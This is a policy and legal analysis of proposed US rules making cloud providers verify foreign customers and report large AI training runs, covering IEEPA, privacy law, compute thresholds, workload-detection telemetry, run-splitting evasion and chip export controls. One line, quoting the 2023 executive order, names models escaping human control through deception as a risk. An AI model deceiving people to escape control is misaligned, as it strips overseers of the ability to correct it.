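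The conclusion rested largely on differing opinions. Some government officials told NSTAC that identity checks would help monitor threats better, partly by standardising the data companies collected. Another official had no data on whether the checks would be useful. Even some representatives of the financial industry, which the government was using as its model, thought their own customer checks had limited value.

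Commerce did not directly answer the objection that skilled hackers would evade the checks, but it did propose that providers update their programs every year as hackers changed their methods. The customer file would be more useful for tracing hackers than for stopping them. Even if the name in it was false, a payment source or internet address might help investigators connect the account to a real person or to another attack.

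NSTAC noted that the effect of driving hackers to foreign providers would depend on the agency. Police who rely on American warrants and subpoenas would lose a source of evidence, while agencies that collect intelligence abroad, such as the National Security Agency, might gain an opportunity.

### Privacy and data-protection law

Identity checks would require companies to hold sensitive information about many people who had done nothing wrong. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) warned that the rule also threatened free speech online. Some people who briefed NSTAC expected that hackers who broke into providers' systems would obtain more personal data.

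The risk could be greatest for people living under authoritarian governments. At least one person told NSTAC that such customers might stop using American servers for fear that their own security services would identify them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was particularly worried that the rule might cover virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet traffic from outsiders, because the bureau had included "proxy services" without defining them.

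To reduce these risks, the bureau dropped national identification numbers and would also require providers to secure the records, for instance with encryption, and limit access to employees who needed them. Providers could share the records with outsiders only where the law or the rule allowed it. These safeguards would offer less protection to a dissident who rented through a local reseller, because the reseller would have to keep the dissident's file and the local government might be able to force the company to hand it over.

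Data-protection law was a separate difficulty. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies collect, store and transfer personal data, and it applies to American companies that serve people in the EU. Several commenters in 2021 asked Commerce to make the checks consistent with the GDPR and with California's privacy law. The bureau replied that it had tried to ensure that they were consistent, "either because the specific information requested is not protected" or because an exemption applied.

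That reply is too vague to settle the matter. NSTAC had noted that privacy laws typically cover names and addresses, and sometimes email and internet addresses, which together make up much of the required file. Commerce would therefore have to rely mainly on exemptions, and it did not identify any. A company that misjudged the law could face an American penalty for collecting too little, or a European fine of up to 4 percent of its annual revenue for mishandling what it collected.

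The timing was also awkward because the EU and the United States had replaced their arrangement for sending personal data to the United States only in July 2023. The EU's highest court had struck down the earlier one because of American surveillance.

### Lost foreign business

Foreign customers who disliked the checks could rent from companies outside the United States. The joint letter described by SIIA warned that foreign customers would lose trust in American providers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected the greatest losses among corporate customers, which would have to disclose their owners and keep the information up to date. It argued that security could also suffer if customers moved to providers that were easier to hack or more exposed to pressure from foreign governments.

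The bureau responded mainly by giving companies flexibility in how they ran the checks and letting them apply for an exemption. It promised to consider the competitive harm to American providers before blocking or restricting foreign accounts, but its cost estimate for the identity checks leaves out lost sales. The coalition did not estimate the losses either. The losses might be modest for the largest companies, which could serve some foreign customers through foreign subsidiaries that the rule did not cover. A small American web host with no foreign subsidiary would not have that option.

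## Which AI training runs would be reported

Unlike the identity files, reports on AI training would go straight to Commerce. Officials would learn which foreign customers were training large models on American machines, even if they had no prior suspicions. These reports would do more than any other part of the 2024 proposal to show the government how computing power is being used.

### Covered transactions

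Section 7.308 of the proposed rule would require an American provider to file a report whenever it had "knowledge" of a "covered transaction". The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a covered transaction as a deal by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in hacking. Its definition of "transaction" includes sales, investments and mergers, whether proposed or completed, so a provider might have to report a deal before the customer had used any chips.

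The bureau gave four examples. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a large enough model on an American provider's machines.

In a less obvious example, an American company buys shares in a foreign AI developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. The investment is a covered transaction if the investor has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a large model. Without this example, a cloud company might have argued that it was investing and had not sold computing power.

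Such ties are common in the AI industry. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules, describes the close financial links between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. Both labs are American, so their use of a backer's machines would normally fall outside the rule. But an American investor that gave cloud credits to a French lab could fall under it.

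The other two examples involve an American company that trains a model for a foreign client. In one, the planned model is too small to report, but during training a change in the procedure or a new finding about the model's abilities gives the company reason to believe that the model will qualify. The deal then becomes a covered transaction. In the other, the company trains the model on machines in someone else's building. The company, not the building's owner, must report the run.

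The bureau took its definition of knowledge from the export-control regulations. A provider has knowledge if it is certain, or aware of a high probability, that a customer is training a large model. Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that the provider consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A cloud company that rented 20,000 linked chips to a foreign customer for five months would therefore have a weak defense if it showed only that it had never asked what they were for.

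A provider exempted for deterring abuse would still report training runs, but would not file an annual certificate describing how it detects them. Commerce would then depend on detection methods that the provider had no regular duty to explain.

The provider would have 15 days to report, counted from the deal or from the day it learned that the deal was covered. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its American supplier, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the deal. These deadlines can conflict. If a reseller discovered a large run 40 days after the deal, it could still report on time, but its supplier would already be late.

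### What Commerce would learn

Much of each report would repeat the customer's identity file. The provider would add the customer's "ultimate beneficial owner" and, for an organisation, the place from which the training request came. It would also describe the training run, giving:

- the estimated number of calculations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices, including the type of chip;
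- the policies for protecting the model's weights, which are the numerical settings that training produces;
- any security incidents in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code, or caused other serious damage.

The security of the weights matters because anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. The bureau did not specify whether it wanted the provider's security record or the developer's. A cloud company could describe its own safeguards, but it would have to ask the customer about past thefts elsewhere. The bureau's estimate of an average of 20 minutes per report looks too low.

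The initial report would not cover the model's purpose, its training data or its results in safety tests. Commerce could ask follow-up questions, which the provider would have 15 days to answer. These could concern any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", so Commerce could have asked about biological weapons even though the government had justified the report as a defence against hackers.

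Commerce would have little power to act on the answers. Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority for it to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. The proposed power to restrict accounts required evidence that foreigners were already using American servers for hacking.

### Defining a large model

Under the bureau's definition, a large AI model must meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern". It must also have capabilities that could assist or automate hacking. The bureau's examples include finding software flaws, tricking people into revealing information and producing disinformation. A capable general-purpose chatbot could help with all of these to some degree, so the capability requirement would exclude few of the largest language models.

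The 2023 order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of adjustable settings, learns from broad data and can do many kinds of task. The model must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyber attacks, and escaping human control through deception. Only the cyber attacks relate directly to the emergency on which the cloud rules were based. The bureau had taken a concept from general AI safety policy and added a condition about hacking.

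A provider could not reliably apply this definition before a model was trained, because even the developer cannot be sure what the model will be able to do. The bureau therefore planned to publish technical conditions in later notices, called interpretive rules, and suggested that the conditions might include a minimum amount of compute. Any model that met them would count as large. Separate notices would make the threshold easier to update, but companies had to comment on the proposal without knowing how many of their customers it would affect.

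The 2023 order did contain an interim test, which would apply until Commerce chose its own conditions. According to the official text in the Federal Register (2023), a model would count if it met both of these requirements:

- **Compute:** training the model takes more than 10^26 operations.
- **Cluster:** the training takes place on linked machines in a single data center, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

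An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, but only for the separate reports it required from AI developers.

When Trump revoked the 2023 order, the interim test also ended. Commerce would need to set a new threshold if it finished the rule now.

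In March 2024, Heim and colleagues described the 10^26 threshold as slightly above the models of the time, so that it would apply only to the next generation. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so it is impossible to list every model that has passed the threshold since then. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, released in 2025, very probably passed it, and newer models from other leading labs likely have too. The proposed rule would not have led to a report on either Grok model, because xAI is a US company and has its own large data center.

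### A run of 145 days

Suppose a British AI lab rents 20,000 chips from an American provider to train one model, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together the chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second. After about 145 days (12.5 million seconds), they reach 10^26 operations, and the model meets the compute requirement.

It may still fail the cluster requirement, which depends on the chips' theoretical maximum speed. Chips work well below that speed in a long training run, partly because they have to wait for data from memory and from one another. If they achieve 34 percent of it, as Heim and colleagues assume, each of the British lab's chips has a maximum of about 1.2 × 10^15 operations per second, and the whole cluster about 2.4 × 10^19, less than a quarter of the required 10^20. To meet the requirement, the lab would need about 85,000 of these chips, or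 20,000 chips more than four times as fast.

Whether a training run would be reported could also depend on how officials counted its operations. A chip can perform more operations per second when it uses less precise numbers, and the order did not specify which precision to use.

Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations. Their figures imply that each chip's useful speed is about half that in the British example, so 20,000 chips would take 270 days. Even the 60,000-chip cluster would not meet the cluster requirement, because its theoretical maximum would be only about 4 × 10^19 operations per second.

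The cluster requirement would therefore have exempted developers willing to train more slowly. At 34 percent of its maximum speed, a cluster that only just qualified would perform 10^26 operations in 34 days. A developer could train an equally large model on a smaller cluster over several months, and its provider would not have to report it. Splitting the machines between two data centers could also avoid a report, because the order counted only machines in a single data center. Commerce could have closed both gaps by basing its own conditions on total compute alone.

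### What a provider can observe

A provider would have to work out how much compute a customer had used and whether the customer had used it for training. Heim and colleagues treat these as separate problems.

The amount of compute is easier to estimate because providers already record it for billing. A provider can multiply the number of chips by their maximum speed, the length of the rental and the share of that speed they probably achieved. By this estimate, the British lab's chips could have performed 10^26 operations in 145 days. The provider could not tell from the estimate whether the chips had trained only one model, because the lab might have trained several smaller models or used some of the chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

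The table summarises the information that Heim and colleagues think providers could use.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can customers disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Measurements of the cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
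| Measurements of each machine | Chip activity, memory traffic | Some do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Content of the work | Code, training data, settings | No | They normally keep it private |

Measurements of the cluster and its machines can help a provider recognise training. In a large run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, but send little outside the cluster. A public chatbot, by contrast, constantly receives users' questions and sends answers. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that providers often already collected this kind of information to improve their services.

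Some evidence suggests that software can sort customers' work automatically. Heim and colleagues cite research based on more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which a program distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt that commercial providers would do as well, because researchers have mostly run the test jobs themselves on only a few kinds of hardware, whereas real customers' work varies much more. An error rate of 5 percent might also be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

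Newer experiments use electrical measurements that do not require access to the customer's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training was easy to recognise because the chip regularly pauses its other calculations to update the model's settings, which leaves a distinctive pattern in its power use.

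This is encouraging for a provider, which owns the chips and could attach sensors to them. But Gargiulo and Kulp measured a single chip, and a reportable run would involve thousands. Other methods provide less information or slow the chip down more. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, used small delays in a chip's responses to estimate how busy it was without relying on the manufacturer's counters, but this doesn't show what the chip was doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes an earlier system that recognised inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but its detailed measurements added an overhead of at least 1,200 percent, which is too much for a provider to impose on a paying customer's work.

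Heim and colleagues suggest that providers supplement their measurements by asking customers with enough chips for a very large run to declare what they are doing. Providers would then check the declarations against the measurements and investigate any mismatch. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a version of this check that compares the electric current supplied to a chip with the work its user has declared. Few customers rent tens of thousands of chips at once, so a provider could look into doubtful cases individually.

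The provider could not use any of these methods to learn whether a model was likely to be good at hacking. It would need to know about the training data or test the model, and cloud companies generally do not look at customers' code or data without permission. Some newer chips have secure areas that might eventually let a customer prove particular facts about a run while keeping everything else secret. When Heim and colleagues wrote, no one had fully tested this approach in commercial use. A provider applying the 2024 proposal would have had to judge a model's danger mainly by its size.

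### Hidden and divided runs

Identifying a reportable training run becomes harder if the customer wants to avoid a report. A developer could use unusual number formats, send misleading traffic to outside networks or choose a less efficient training method. The lost efficiency might make such tricks too expensive in a run that already costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Heim and colleagues, but a state-backed developer might accept the extra cost.

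Researchers now study attempts to disguise training as other work. Gargiulo and Kulp's reported 97 percent accuracy is for ordinary work, but they also made another 680 recordings of training that they had tried to disguise as inference. The test collection in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* contains 93 training jobs, 59 of which imitate inference or work unrelated to AI.

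Instead of disguising a run, a customer could split it between providers. The British lab might rent 20,000 chips from one American company for 73 days, save the half-trained model, and finish training it on another company's chips. Each provider would record about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the compute threshold, and neither would see the other's bills. If the lab told the first provider about its plan, that provider would probably have to report, because the deal "could result" in a large model. Otherwise, the provider might have no reason to think that the training would continue elsewhere. If the second company were foreign and did not resell American services, it would have no duty to report, even if it knew about both halves of the run.

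Heim and colleagues compare splitting a training run among providers to the way money launderers break up large payments to avoid bank reports. They argue that a single provider can easily detect a run spread over its own data centers, but that several providers would have to share information about their customers to detect one split among them. That would raise problems of commercial secrecy and competition law. They also recommend looking at how fast a customer uses compute, as well as the total. A provider could then ask questions about anyone who rented 20,000 linked chips, even for a few weeks.

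They are fairly optimistic that a well-chosen threshold would discourage developers from splitting training runs among providers. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few companies can supply that much compute. The argument works for a model that needs 10^27 operations or more. It is much weaker for one that needs 1.5 × 10^26, which could be split between two providers without either reaching the threshold. It also weakens as more companies build large data centers.

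An American developer would not need any of these methods to avoid a report from its cloud provider. If a Californian lab with no foreign owners rented the same 20,000 chips to train the same model for its own use, the provider would not have to report the run, even if it used the same billing records and measurements to establish for certain that the run had passed 10^26 operations.

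## Why domestic customers were left out

Commerce may have exempted American customers because the emergency law behind the cloud rules concerns foreign threats. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave only a version of this reason, that the 2021 order told it to verify foreign persons. Officials may also have expected to hear from American labs directly, because Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their own largest models. This second explanation is an inference from the structure of that order.

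### Emergency powers

To use IEEPA, which Congress passed in 1977, a president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must also have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The emergency behind the cloud rules meets this test because it concerns hacking from abroad. Biden again cited "increasing threats by foreign actors" when he amended that emergency in January 2025 (White House, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2025).

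Even in an emergency, the president can act only on certain transactions. *Presidential authorities*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains IEEPA's main powers, lets a president investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The president can regulate these dealings through orders to Americans. If a British lab rents servers in Virginia, for example, the order can go to the American company that owns the servers.

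IEEPA explicitly lets the president require "any person" to keep a full record of a transaction the act covers, and to report on it under oath before, during or after the transaction. Both proposed cloud duties fit this power, since the identity file is a record and the notice of a large training run is a report. The president may also demand any information "otherwise necessary to enforce" the main powers, which could matter for domestic customers.

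IEEPA does not let a president regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on these exceptions when they blocked Trump's attempt to use IEEPA against the video app TikTok, which included a ban on providing it with internet hosting. A rule that only requires cloud providers to identify who is renting a server is less open to this objection, but a foreign publisher might well raise it if Commerce shut down its web server.

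### "Persons" and "foreign persons"

In the preamble to his 2021 order, Trump wrote that the United States must ensure that cloud companies "verify the identity of persons obtaining an IaaS account". Read literally, that covers Americans too. In section 1, which contains the instructions to Commerce, he used the narrower phrase "a foreign person that obtains an Account".

Someone may have deliberately narrowed the order, but loose drafting is at least as likely. The rest of the preamble is about foreign hackers, and it describes the order's record-keeping power as applying to "foreign transactions". Either way, Commerce had to follow section 1, because a preamble explains an order's purpose and gives no instructions.

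Commerce had some room to go further. Trump authorised the secretary of commerce to use all of the president's IEEPA powers "as may be necessary to carry out the purposes of this order". The department could have cited this sentence to justify verifying every customer, on the grounds that foreign hackers would otherwise pose as Americans, but it did not. The Bureau of Industry and Security summarised the order as requiring companies to collect information from "prospective customers" and verify "all foreign customers", which matches the split between identification and verification in its proposal.

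### How far IEEPA could reach

The best argument for verifying Americans under IEEPA is that a cloud company cannot identify its foreign customers without asking every customer for some information. Commerce could argue that enforcing a rule about foreigners therefore requires checking every customer's identity. It already relied partly on this reasoning when it proposed "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person.

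The argument no longer applies once the provider has established that a customer is American and has no foreign owners. Logging that customer's internet addresses for years, or reporting its AI training, would not help anyone find a foreigner. Suppose Commerce feared that a Californian lab's model could help people make biological weapons. If the lab, its owners, its servers and the danger were all in the United States, the president would have no foreign threat to declare an emergency about, and there would be no foreign interest in the deal.

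Many other customers whom the bureau would exempt seem to be within IEEPA's reach. The proposal would treat a Chinese student in Boston as a US person because of location, but the student is still a "national" of a foreign country, which is the term IEEPA uses. A Delaware subsidiary of a large Chinese corporation may have no foreign beneficial owner, but its parent clearly has an interest in its property. Courts have read the statute's phrase "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could use IEEPA to freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois if foreigners had a beneficial interest in them.

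The bureau's statement of purpose borrows IEEPA's wording when it mentions accounts "in which foreign persons have an interest". The bureau's 25 percent ownership test is much narrower than that wording. IEEPA's limits therefore explain why a wholly American lab was exempt, but the Boston student and the Chinese subsidiary were exempt because Trump chose a definition of "US person" that is common in American sanctions rules.

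### The tariff ruling

Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from all of America's trading partners. In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited the act in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, where six of the nine justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them.

The ruling probably does not affect record-keeping duties. The majority noted that Congress listed many specific powers in IEEPA but did not include tariffs. The list does include requiring records and reports. The majority also considered it significant that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in nearly half a century. The Treasury, by contrast, has long required companies to keep records of transactions covered by IEEPA sanctions.

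The ruling gives some reason to doubt that IEEPA could be used to oversee American AI companies in general. Chief Justice John Roberts described the act's powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A cloud company is engaged in foreign commerce when it rents servers to a British lab, but not when it rents them to a Californian lab with no foreign owners. Roberts's description is only a hint about how the Court might rule on domestic rentals, since the justices were not considering domestic transactions and declined to define the full extent of the president's power even over imports.

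Roberts and two other justices also applied the "major questions" doctrine, which requires a president who claims a power of great economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it. The three saw no reason to exempt emergency laws. Commerce's highest estimate of the cloud rules' cost to companies was $171.7 million a year, far less than the $4 trillion by which the government expected the tariffs to reduce the deficit. But a president who tried to supervise the whole AI industry under an emergency declared over foreign hackers would invite the same objection.

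### Records about Americans

The Constitution probably did not require Commerce to exempt American customers from the checks. Banks already identify their American customers, and the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring banks to keep these records in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it ruled that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not protect a customer's ordinary bank records, because the customer has shared the information with the bank.

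Later cases restrict how the government obtains records more than whether companies must keep them. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers without giving hotel owners a chance to challenge the inspection first, but left in place the duty to keep the registers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court generally required police to get a warrant for a phone's location history, even though a phone company holds the data. An American cloud customer might argue that a long log of internet addresses is similar, since an address can show roughly where someone was. Lower courts have mostly rejected that comparison.

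Federal privacy law is a more practical obstacle. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer storage or computing to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, warrant or court order. Investigators need only a subpoena for basic details such as a customer's name, address, means of payment and IP address. Those details make up much of the file that Trump wanted providers to keep on foreign customers. The identity checks fit this law well because providers would keep the files until investigators asked for them. Automatic reports to Commerce about who was training AI models would be harder to reconcile with it.

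IEEPA may protect providers from liability for reporting foreign customers. Courts cannot hold a company liable for what it does in good faith to comply with the act, so a provider that reported a British lab would have a defense if the lab sued in the United States. The provider could not count on that defense if it reported a wholly American lab, because IEEPA probably would not authorize the report.

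Congress could remove these difficulties by passing a law that requires the reports and specifies how they fit with the Stored Communications Act. It would not need an emergency or a foreign customer, just as it did not for the bank rules.

### Reports from American developers

Biden did have a law he could apply to American AI companies, the Defense Production Act of 1950. It gives presidents various powers to ensure that industry can supply the country's defense, including the power to demand information from companies. Commerce uses that power to survey industries that matter to the military. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, notes that Biden relied on the act for the AI testing and reporting requirements in section 4.2 of the 2023 order.

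The foreign-customer requirements are in the same section, but their legal basis is IEEPA. Biden reported the order to Congress under that act on the day he signed it. In his letter, printed as the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023), he described the order as a further step in the emergency over foreign hacking.

Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told Commerce to collect two kinds of report within 90 days. The first was from companies that were developing the most powerful general-purpose models, or intended to. According to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, they had to disclose their training activities and plans, who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected the training and the weights from attackers, and how the model performed when testers tried to find flaws in it. The second was from anyone who acquired, developed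 or possessed a large computing cluster, and had to give the cluster's location and computing power.

In section 4.2(b), Biden used the same interim figures as for foreign customers, 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, but combined them differently. A cloud company would report a foreign customer's model only if the training run exceeded both figures. An American developer had to report any model above 10^26 operations, whatever machines it used. A cloud company would not have had to report the British lab that trained a model on 20,000 chips in 145 days, because the lab's cluster was too small. An American lab that did the same would have had to report its model and share its safety-test results, which a cloud company normally does not have.

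Commerce began with a mandatory survey. By September 2024 it had received the first answers from major AI developers and compute providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. It then proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would notify Commerce every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send them questions, and they would have 30 days to answer. A company that had reported once and had nothing new to report would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. Commerce also raised the network speed in the cluster test from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It estimated that at most 15 companies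 exceeded the thresholds at the time.

The reports would have come from US persons, whom Commerce defined almost exactly as it had in the cloud proposal. US persons would therefore have reported on themselves, while cloud companies reported on everyone else. This is the best evidence that officials left domestic customers out of the cloud reports because they expected to get the same information from US persons directly.

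The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the reports to address more than hacking. Its announcement said they would help ensure that AI met strict standards for safety and reliability, could withstand cyberattacks and carried little risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state groups.

The Defense Production Act also weakens the legal explanation, at least for the AI reports. Its power to demand information is not limited to foreign transactions, and Biden was already using it to make cloud companies report their clusters. He could plausibly have asked them to name the American customers who used those clusters for very large training runs. Critics who thought he had stretched a law about defense supplies would have objected, and the privacy problem would have remained. He did not ask, presumably because the developers were going to report the same runs.

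However, the developers' reports were not the reason Americans were exempt from identity checks. Trump created that exemption nearly three years before Biden asked developers for any reports, and a lab's report on how it trained a model would not help investigators trace a hacker who had rented one cheap server.

When Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, he also ended the instruction to collect reports from American developers. Commerce had not yet finalized its September 2024 proposal. The Defense Production Act does not depend on that order, so a later president could use it to demand similar reports. The act's information power would have to be in force at the time, and Congress must renew it periodically.

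### Developers' reports and providers' reports

The Commerce Department can compel a lab in California to answer questions, so it makes sense to question that lab directly. It usually can't compel a lab in London, so when a foreign lab trains a model on American servers, the cloud company may be the only party that Commerce can question.

A developer's report is reliable only if the developer is honest. Heim and colleagues warn that AI companies have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing, and suggest that cloud companies also record and validate very large uses of compute by domestic customers. The government could then compare those records with the developers' reports.

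The difference matters most for a developer that officials have never heard of. A small American company might raise money quietly and rent enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations. If it files no report, because it wants secrecy or doesn't know about the rule, Commerce learns nothing from it. The cloud company's cluster report would give a location and an amount of computing power, but no customer's name. If the cloud company reported the training run, that report would identify the developer.

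In 2024 this danger was probably small. Commerce thought very few companies were above the thresholds and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. An unknown developer becomes more likely to cross them as chips improve and a run of 10^26 operations gets cheaper.

Cloud companies could also help expose a false report. Suppose a well-known American lab rents 20,000 chips, which together perform 8 × 10^18 useful operations per second, and trains a model for 174 days, using about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The lab tells Commerce that the run took only 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. At the same speed, a run of that size would have taken 130 days, so the cloud company's bills would show 44 unexplained days. That would give Commerce a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the lab had lied, because the lab could say it had spent the time on smaller experiments.

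The table compares the two kinds of report in these and some other cases.

| Situation | Developer's own report | Cloud company's report |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown American developer rents a large cluster | Reveals nothing unless the developer files | Identifies the developer |
| A known developer understates its compute | Repeats the false figure | Can expose it through billing records |
| A developer misstates its safety tests | Repeats the false claim | Usually cannot expose it |
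| A developer splits a run between two companies | Gives the full total, if honest | Covers only one part of the run |
| A developer trains in its own data center | Reveals the run, if honest | No independent report exists |

The last case is a serious weakness of relying on cloud companies, because several leading developers own their data centers. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer should not be able to avoid the rules by classing its use of compute as internal. Extending the rules to such companies would close that loophole, but the report would still come from the developer. Commerce would at least learn from a cluster report where the machines were, and a data center of that size is hard to hide.

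Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies' reports to complement rules for developers, not replace them. The Biden administration planned to use developers' reports for Americans and cloud companies' reports for foreigners, so it could not routinely have checked one against the other for either group.

### What American developers must report now

At the end of 2026, no federal law requires American developers to report large training runs. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, sets up voluntary federal oversight of the most advanced models but does not create a licensing requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Developers can share a model with the government for up to 30 days before releasing it. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks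 a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). State law is stricter. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden used. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety plans and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Both laws rely on developers' own reports and do not require cloud companies to verify them.

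## From reporting foreign customers to restricting Chinese ones

Under the 2024 proposal, a cloud company that reported a large training run by a lab in Beijing could have kept renting chips to the lab. Export controls are stricter because a company must get a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security before sending a restricted item abroad, and the bureau can refuse.

Since October 2022 the bureau has used export controls to limit China's supply of advanced AI chips. But these controls applied to the chips themselves, so a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could often rent them over the internet.

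### Why renting a chip was not an export

Export rules apply when an item moves. An export sends a chip out of the United States, a "reexport" sends it from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer" gives it a new user or purpose within the same foreign country. When a customer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Virginia, the customer sends data to the chip and receives the results, but the chip stays where it is and keeps the same owner.

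The bureau adopted this reasoning in an advisory opinion of January 2009, which concluded that export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed the position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau also took the view that letting a foreigner run a program on an American server was not an export of the program, provided that the user could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

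The opinion dates from several years before developers began training AI models on thousands of chips. An AI developer wants a chip for the calculations it performs, so renting one can be almost as good as owning one.

The difference between buying and renting grew as the bureau tightened its rules on sales. On November 17, 2023, it began to require a license to send advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or "Country Group D:5", the bureau's list of more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. The requirement applies even if the recipient is located elsewhere, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in guidance in May 2026. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a license to buy the chips but could rent them from a Singaporean company without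 one.

In January 2026 the bureau relaxed its policy on shipping some less powerful chips directly from the United States to China, and it now reviews those license applications case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that there are enough of the chips for American buyers. The bureau kept its presumption of refusing licenses for Chinese-owned companies in other countries, according to the Federal Register (2026). For these chips, a company in Shanghai may therefore have a better chance of a license than its subsidiary in Singapore.

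Data center operators already had some duties. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warned that even a foreign operator would break American law by knowingly buying chips exported without a required license. After the May 2026 guidance, Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* advised exporters to investigate buyers' owners rigorously, but added that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using the chips they had, at least until further notice.

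### Chinese customers

Reporters have found Chinese customers renting restricted chips both in the United States and in other countries. In August 2024 Reuters reported on more than 50 Chinese procurement documents in which at least 11 organisations sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000, through a Chinese intermediary, on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. That would have bought roughly one H100, so the university was not trying to train a leading model. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a much larger customer. In June 2024 The Information reported that it was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States.

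Chinese companies have also used data centers in Southeast Asia. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, which would hold about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. That November the newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a data center in Jakarta. Arrangements like these were generally legal at the time.

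The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, is different. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If they went there without a license, the export rules already prohibited it, and Commerce needed to enforce those rules better rather than write a new one on renting.

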